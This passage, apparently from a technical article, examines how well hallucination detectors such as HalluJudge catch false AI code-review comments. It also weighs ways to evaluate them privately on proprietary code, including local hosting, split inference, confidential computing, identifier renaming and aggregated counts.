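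That figure is much less impressive than it sounds, because a judge that approved every comment would average 83%. Developers liked 370 of the 557 comments, so that judge would have a consistency of 66% and a coverage of 100%.

The judge flagged about 42% of the comments that developers disliked and 35% of those they liked, as calculated from the published percentages. A company that used this judge as a filter would hide more than a third of the comments its developers found useful while removing less than half of the others.

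This doesn't prove that the judge was wrong, because developers' reactions don't measure whether a comment is true. A developer may dislike a correct comment about something trivial, or give a thumbs-up to be polite, as the paper acknowledges. More seriously, a developer may like a false comment because it sounds right. For example, an engineer who doesn't know the accounting library would probably welcome the advice that post_entry is safe to retry. The reactions can help the company find comments that annoy people, but it needs checked labels to find the false ones.

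### What the changed lines leave out

HalluJudge receives only the diff and the comment. In another of the paper's examples, these were enough to show that the comment was wrong. A reviewer suggested calling `isPresent()` on a value, but the diff called `.length()` on the same value, which showed that it was a string and had no `isPresent()` method.

The SQL example is less clear because the changed lines pass a user ID to a function defined elsewhere. If that function builds a database query from the ID without checking it, the warning about SQL injection could be correct and important. The diff alone isn't enough to tell, so a claim it doesn't support isn't necessarily false.

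The same problem arises in the accounting library. Suppose a change adds the line `ledger.post_entry(account, dollars)`. An automatic reviewer comments that `post_entry` takes cents, so the amount needs multiplying by 100. It also comments that `post_entry` ignores repeated calls, so an automatic retry would be safe. Nothing in the new line supports either comment, so both are hallucinations under HalluJudge's definition. A strict filter would hide the false comment about retries, but also the correct comment about cents, which would have prevented the 40-cent refund.

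A false claim can also have support in the diff, as this one would if the agent had added a code comment saying "safe to call twice".

The company could reduce both problems by giving the judge the source code of every function that the changed lines call, and by adding a verdict for claims that the evidence doesn't settle, an option Liu and colleagues' annotators had. The code of post_entry would provide evidence for the comment about cents and against the one about retries.

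## Checking code that may not leave its owner

A judge model works better when it has the source code of every function that a change calls, but a company's contracts or security rules may forbid sending that code to anyone. Gao and colleagues cite work on code completion in industry in which privacy constraints ruled out commercial services. The accounting company already has the library, so it needs a way to run detectors, or let someone else evaluate them, without sharing the library's code.

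### What each detector reveals

| Detector | What it needs | Who else sees this if an outside provider runs the model |
|---|---|---|
| Name lookup or type checker | The generated code, the project and its packages | Nobody, because no model is involved |
| Running the code | The program, test data and a safe environment | Nobody, if the environment belongs to the company |
| Comparing repeated answers | The prompt and several answers to it | The model's provider |
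| Judge model | The output and any evidence | The judge's provider |
| Probe | Hidden states, and labelled examples for training | The model's provider, which also has the prompt |

Prompts can leak private information, and so can the answers. For example, a refund routine that calls post_entry shows how the ledger works. HalluJudge prompts for an explanation that refers to specific evidence in the changed code, so a log of its verdicts would contain pieces of that code. A label such as "Wrong, post_entry takes cents" documents part of the library, and a few thousand such labels would document much of it. Publishing even a handful of examples reveals some of this information. Looking up an internal package on a public registry also reveals its name, which an attacker could then register.

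The company also can't protect its code just by sending hidden states instead of text to somebody else's probe, because an attacker may be able to recover the text from those numbers. *NOIR* (Nguyen, Ton and colleagues, 2026) describes one attack that reconstructs text from embeddings, the lists of numbers that a model computes from it, and another that works from gradients, the corrections that a model computes during training.

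### Running detectors on the owner's machines

The simplest arrangement is to install everything locally. The company runs its own type checker, downloads an open model to act as a judge, trains a probe on that model or another, and blocks the machine's outside connections. All these parts exist, and Aiersilan's probes needed only a consumer graphics card.

A local detector does very little to keep code private if the coding agent runs on a provider's servers, because the provider has already received the code. To keep the code in-house, the company has to run the agent locally too, which takes much more computing power and may mean using a weaker model.

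Small judges also make more mistakes. In *Do Machines Struggle Where Humans Do?*, Le, Nguyen and Nguyen (2026) had seven small open models predict the output of 20 functions, each under 15 lines long. DeepSeek-R1-Qwen-7B was right 63.8% of the time and SmolLM3-3B 45.0%, while the other five scored below 16%. Computer science undergraduates averaged 40%. Some of the prompts included distracting code or limited the model to 50 tokens, so these models should do better with a sensible prompt. Newer models should also do better. But a judge has to work out what post_entry does when someone calls it twice, and a model that often gets short functions wrong can't do that reliably.

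NOIR is a compromise for companies that can't afford to host a large model. The company runs the first few and last few layers of an open model, and a cloud provider runs the layers in between. Only intermediate numbers cross the network. The company randomises the numbers that represent each token and secretly shuffles the vocabulary to make the intermediate numbers harder to turn back into text.

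Nguyen and colleagues built a working coding assistant, NOIR, this way. It solved 38.7% of BigCodeBench tasks, which they report as a drop of 1.77% from the original model, at about a tenth of what it would cost the client to host the whole model. They tested privacy against a provider that follows the protocol but tries to read what it receives. They did not test hallucination detection. A probe could presumably use the layers on the company's side, but in two of the three models Aiersilan tested, probes worked best in the middle layers, which NOIR leaves in the cloud.

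### Hardware-protected computation

A trusted execution environment is a part of a computer that the hardware isolates from the machine's own operator. Asad and Grunseid (2026), in *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, describe a version that covers both an Intel processor and Nvidia graphics processors (GPUs). A company could use it to run a detector on somebody else's machine:

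1. The operator loads the detector into a virtual machine whose memory the processor encrypts with keys that the operator doesn't have.
2. The hardware measures the software it has loaded and signs the measurement with a key that traces back to the manufacturer. This step is called attestation.
3. The company checks the signature and compares the measurement with that of the detector it agreed to. The GPU supplies its own signed report.
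4. If everything matches, the company sends its code in encrypted form, and the software decrypts it only inside the protected environment.

This could solve a problem with closed models, where the provider has the hidden states and the company has the library. The provider could load its model and a probe, the company could load its code, and neither would see what the other had loaded. This use is still a proposal. The performance studies below ran ordinary language models on rented or company hardware, without hallucination detectors.

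*Confidential Computing on NVIDIA Hopper GPUs* (Zhu, Yin and colleagues, 2024) found that confidential computing slowed most queries on Nvidia's H100 by less than 7%. *Confidential LLM Inference* (Chrapek, Copik and Mettaz, 2025) measured a 4–8% loss of throughput, the work completed per second.

*Benchmarking Confidential GPU Inference on NVIDIA H100 under Intel TDX* (Wang, Waqas and Smith, 2026) found a larger effect on a machine rented from Google Cloud. The first token of an answer took 21.8% longer to arrive with one model and 27.8% longer with another. Throughput fell by 15.0% and 17.5% relative to the ordinary run. The paper reports these gaps as 17.7% and 21.1% because it calculates them relative to the protected run, which gives the extra capacity a company would need to make up the loss.

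Much of the variation may come from software settings. On Nvidia's newer B200, Asad and Grunseid measured losses of about 1–3% with a well-configured system and 30–40% with standard settings. Each instruction to the GPU takes at least 12 microseconds longer under protection because it travels over an encrypted channel. In a test program that sent about 181 instructions per step, each step took 2.41 times as long. When the program recorded each step in advance and sent it as one instruction, it took only 1.04 times as long. Asad and Grunseid work for Confidential.ai, so an independent measurement on the same hardware would be useful.

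Judge models may incur higher penalties than these averages. HalluJudge's simplest prompt used roughly 3,000 input tokens and fewer than 90 output tokens, and Asad and Grunseid list long inputs with short outputs among the causes of high penalties. They attribute the penalty to encrypted traffic between GPUs while the model processes the prompt. A judge small enough to fit on one GPU should avoid most of this penalty.

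None of this shows that the protection works. Asad and Grunseid state that they didn't audit any security property, and Wang and colleagues worked without Secure Boot, which checks the software that starts a machine. Attestation only identifies the software, so a detector that copies private code into an outside log would pass attestation and still leak the code. The company therefore has to inspect the detector first or trust someone who has.

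### Renaming code before sending it

A cheaper idea is to send the code to an ordinary cloud model with its names removed. Software on the company's machine replaces every private name with a meaningless one, keeps a list of the replacements, and uses the list to translate the answer back. The refund routine might become:

```python
def f1(v1, v2):
    m1.f2(v1, v2)
```

Experiments disagree about how much this harms a model's accuracy. In *When Names Disappear*, Le, Pham and colleagues (2025) tested large models on summarizing code and predicting programs' output. *Post-Hoc Attention Steering of Large Language Models for Robust Code Understanding* (2026) reports how a smaller model performed at predicting output. In *Robustness and Trade-offs for Code LLMs on Protected Code*, Wen, Guo and colleagues (2026) had seven models translate short functions into Python and then ran the translations.

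| Model and task | Original code | Disguised code | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, summarising classes (score out of 100) | 87.3 | 58.7 | Le and colleagues (2025) |
| Llama 4 Maverick, predicting output | 80.2% | 65.3% | Le and colleagues (2025) |
| Qwen2.5-7B, predicting output on HumanEval-X | 76.5% | 40.2% | *Post-Hoc Attention Steering* |
| Qwen2.5-7B, predicting output on CruxEval-X | 83.1% | 74.5% | *Post-Hoc Attention Steering* |
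| DeepSeek-R1-Qwen-7B, predicting output | 63.8% | 64.2% | Le and colleagues (2026) |
| GPT-4.1, translating functions | 92.9% | 90.0% | Wen and colleagues |
| Qwen2.5-Coder 14B, translating functions | 71.8% | 59.6% | Wen and colleagues |

The last two rows average five kinds of disguise, including the insertion of useless code. Wen and colleagues report each kind separately for Java, where simple renaming did not reduce accuracy on average. The seven models translated 58.2% of the renamed functions correctly, compared with 54.1% of the originals. But these were small, self-contained functions, and a company's code depends much more on what its names mean.

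Renaming can make summaries worse because names often indicate what the code is for. In one example, GPT-4o recognised a Minesweeper game from its original names, but after renaming it described updates to a grid line by line and never mentioned the game. The effect was much smaller for solutions to programming-contest problems, where most names are only a letter or two long.

The drop in output prediction is more surprising, because renaming doesn't change what a program does. One reason for it is that familiar names help a model recall memorised answers. The same researchers changed the inputs to benchmark programs so that the old answers were wrong. Llama 4 Maverick gave the old answer nine times with the original names and five times when the names were strings of similar-looking characters. Renaming can therefore prevent some hallucinations as well as cause others.

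#### Errors that renaming hides or creates

In the renamed refund routine, nothing shows that v2 is in dollars. Renaming also turns the library's parameter amount_cents into something like v4, so a judge with the function's definition still lacks the clearest sign of the mistake. A model asked to explain f2 may guess its purpose incorrectly.

The call to add_entry is a different case. If the software replaces every name, add_entry becomes f3 and looks as real as any other function. If it replaces only names that exist in the library, add_entry stays readable, but the software has then already found that the function doesn't exist, so the company doesn't need the cloud model to catch that error.

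Renaming can turn a harmless invented call into a dangerous one. Suppose the company labels its functions f1 to f200 and asks a cloud model for new code. The model invents a call to f8, which was not in its prompt. In the company's list, f8 stands for void_entry, a real function that cancels entries, so the invented call now passes a name lookup. Long random labels make such a collision very unlikely. On Wen and colleagues' Java tasks, random labels gave an average of 56.6%, slightly below the 58.2% for numbered ones.

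The labels should be meaningless, since DeepSeek-R1-Qwen-7B's accuracy fell to 51.8% when the new names suggested the wrong purpose. *Poisoned Identifiers Survive LLM Deobfuscation* (2026) also reports that wrong but plausible names persisted in code that Claude Opus 4.6 reconstructed. Asking the model to restore the names first isn't a good remedy, because it lowered accuracy for six of the seven models Wen and colleagues tested.

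#### What renamed code still gives away

*More Context, Mixed Results* (Queyrut, Schiavoni and colleagues, 2026) tested how well three models could recover the original names in 51 Java projects. The best result was 16.4% of names overall and 32.9% of field names. These figures count only exact matches, but in one case a model proposed getResource for getURL and logger for log, which would tell a competitor nearly as much. However, the researchers couldn't rule out that two of the models had seen the projects in training, so private names may be harder to recover.

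The algorithm may be a more valuable secret than the names, and renaming protects it only weakly. GPT-4.1 turned 90% of the disguised functions into working Python, so it could reproduce what they did. A model that can still check the code properly can usually also reveal how it works. Renaming is still useful for hiding customer or product names.

### Keeping the code inside and publishing totals

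A company can also evaluate a detector itself and publish only the overall results, as Atlassian did with HalluJudge. Atlassian's code may still have left the company's own machines, because the judges were commercial models from Google and OpenAI, although Tantithamthavorn and colleagues write that all data remained in "controlled enterprise environments".

Published totals are hard to check. The HalluJudge sample covered 97 changes from 14 projects, while the automatic reviewer works on 2,500 repositories. The paper gives a margin of error of 10 percentage points for this sample, but that margin applies to proportions of all changes. Recall is measured only on the 32 hallucinated comments, so a recall of 85% would have a margin of about 12 points. Outsiders also can't tell how many of the 32 the best judge caught. Publishing the four counts of correct and incorrect verdicts would have shown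 this without revealing any code.

Several companies could test a hallucination detector together in a federated evaluation. A coordinator would send each company the same detector, and each would run it on its own code and return only counts of the results. An attested environment could add up the counts so that the coordinator never saw any one company's results. These are proposals rather than existing trials. Federated training is riskier, because companies usually return gradients or updated weights, and attacks can reconstruct text from gradients.

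Totals can leak too. If the coordinator reports 310 missed errors across nine companies and later 352 across ten, anyone can work out that the tenth company missed 42. Differential privacy limits what a published result reveals by adding random noise. For two datasets x and x′ that differ in one output, and any possible published result O, it requires

P(M(x) = O) ≤ e^ε × P(M(x′) = O)

where M is the noisy calculation and a smaller ε gives more privacy. With ε = 1, noise with a standard deviation of about 1.4 is enough to protect one output in a single count. Hiding a whole company's 42 missed errors would take far more noise, so it is easier for the coordinator to publish once, after every company has finished.

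### What an outsider can verify

| Arrangement | The detector ran as described | The labels were sound | The sample was representative |
|---|---|---|---|
| Owner's machines | Only if the outsider trusts the owner | Only if the outsider trusts the owner | Only if the outsider trusts the owner |
| Attested environment | Yes, if the attested software also signs its results | Only labels that the software produces itself, such as compiler errors | The software can prove a random draw from the files it received, but not that it received them all |
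| Renamed code | Yes, by running the detector again | Often for names and arguments, rarely for units or purpose | No |
| Totals only | No, though the outsider can check whether the numbers are consistent | Only indirectly, from how often annotators agreed | Only from the company's account of its sampling |

Technology helps most with the first column. Somebody who understands post_entry still has to decide whether a call is wrong, and somebody has to confirm that the company didn't leave out its worst projects.

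### A study across several companies

Gao and colleagues call for benchmarks that include private repositories. Some companies will grant access to their code, as 18 startups agreed to do for Scale AI's SWE-Bench Pro, and they should agree more readily to a study that needs only counts. The following design is a proposal for combining existing tools.

Twenty companies with different programming languages and amounts of documentation would take part. Before seeing any results, they would agree on what counts as a hallucination, which detectors to test, and each detector's threshold, and they would promise to publish whatever the outcome. Each company would list its recent code changes and give the coordinator a cryptographic fingerprint of the list. The fingerprint reveals nothing useful about the list, but an auditor could later use it to confirm that the company hadn't altered the list.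 The coordinator would then supply random numbers to select 150 changes.

At each company, the same open model would attempt the selected tasks on local machines. An open model allows testing of probes as well as type checkers, judges and repeated sampling. Two engineers who know the code would label every output without seeing the detectors' scores. Their labels would include outputs that no detector flagged, which are needed to calculate recall. They would record invented names, silent misuse and false explanations separately, so that a detector couldn't appear effective just by catching calls like add_entry.

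An auditor bound by a confidentiality agreement would visit each company and relabel a random tenth of the outputs to check the labels. The coordinator would mix in some outputs from public code and compare the detectors' scores on them with its own, to check that the detectors ran properly. Each company would release only the counts of correct and incorrect verdicts for each detector and type of error, and how often the annotators and the auditor agreed.

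If labelling takes ten minutes per output, each company would need about 50 hours of engineers' time. Suppose 15% of the 3,000 outputs contain hallucinations, which gives 450, and a detector catches 80% of them. If the outputs were independent, the margin of error for recall would be 3.7 percentage points. But errors from one company resemble each other, which reduces the effective sample size by a factor of roughly

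1 + (m − 1)ρ

where m is the number of hallucinations per company and ρ measures how alike they are. With m = 22.5 and ρ = 0.05, the factor is about 2.1 and the margin grows to 5.3 points. Ten companies with 300 outputs each would cost the same in total but have a margin of 6.6 points, so it is better to recruit more companies than to label more code at each.

The coordinator would also run the study on public projects of similar size and language to estimate how much accuracy detectors lose on private code. As with SWE-Bench Pro, a gap could have causes other than privacy. The hardest problem to fix is that companies would choose whether to take part. Those with good tests and spare engineers are more likely to volunteer, and detectors probably work better on their code than on an accounting library with no documentation and one maintainer.
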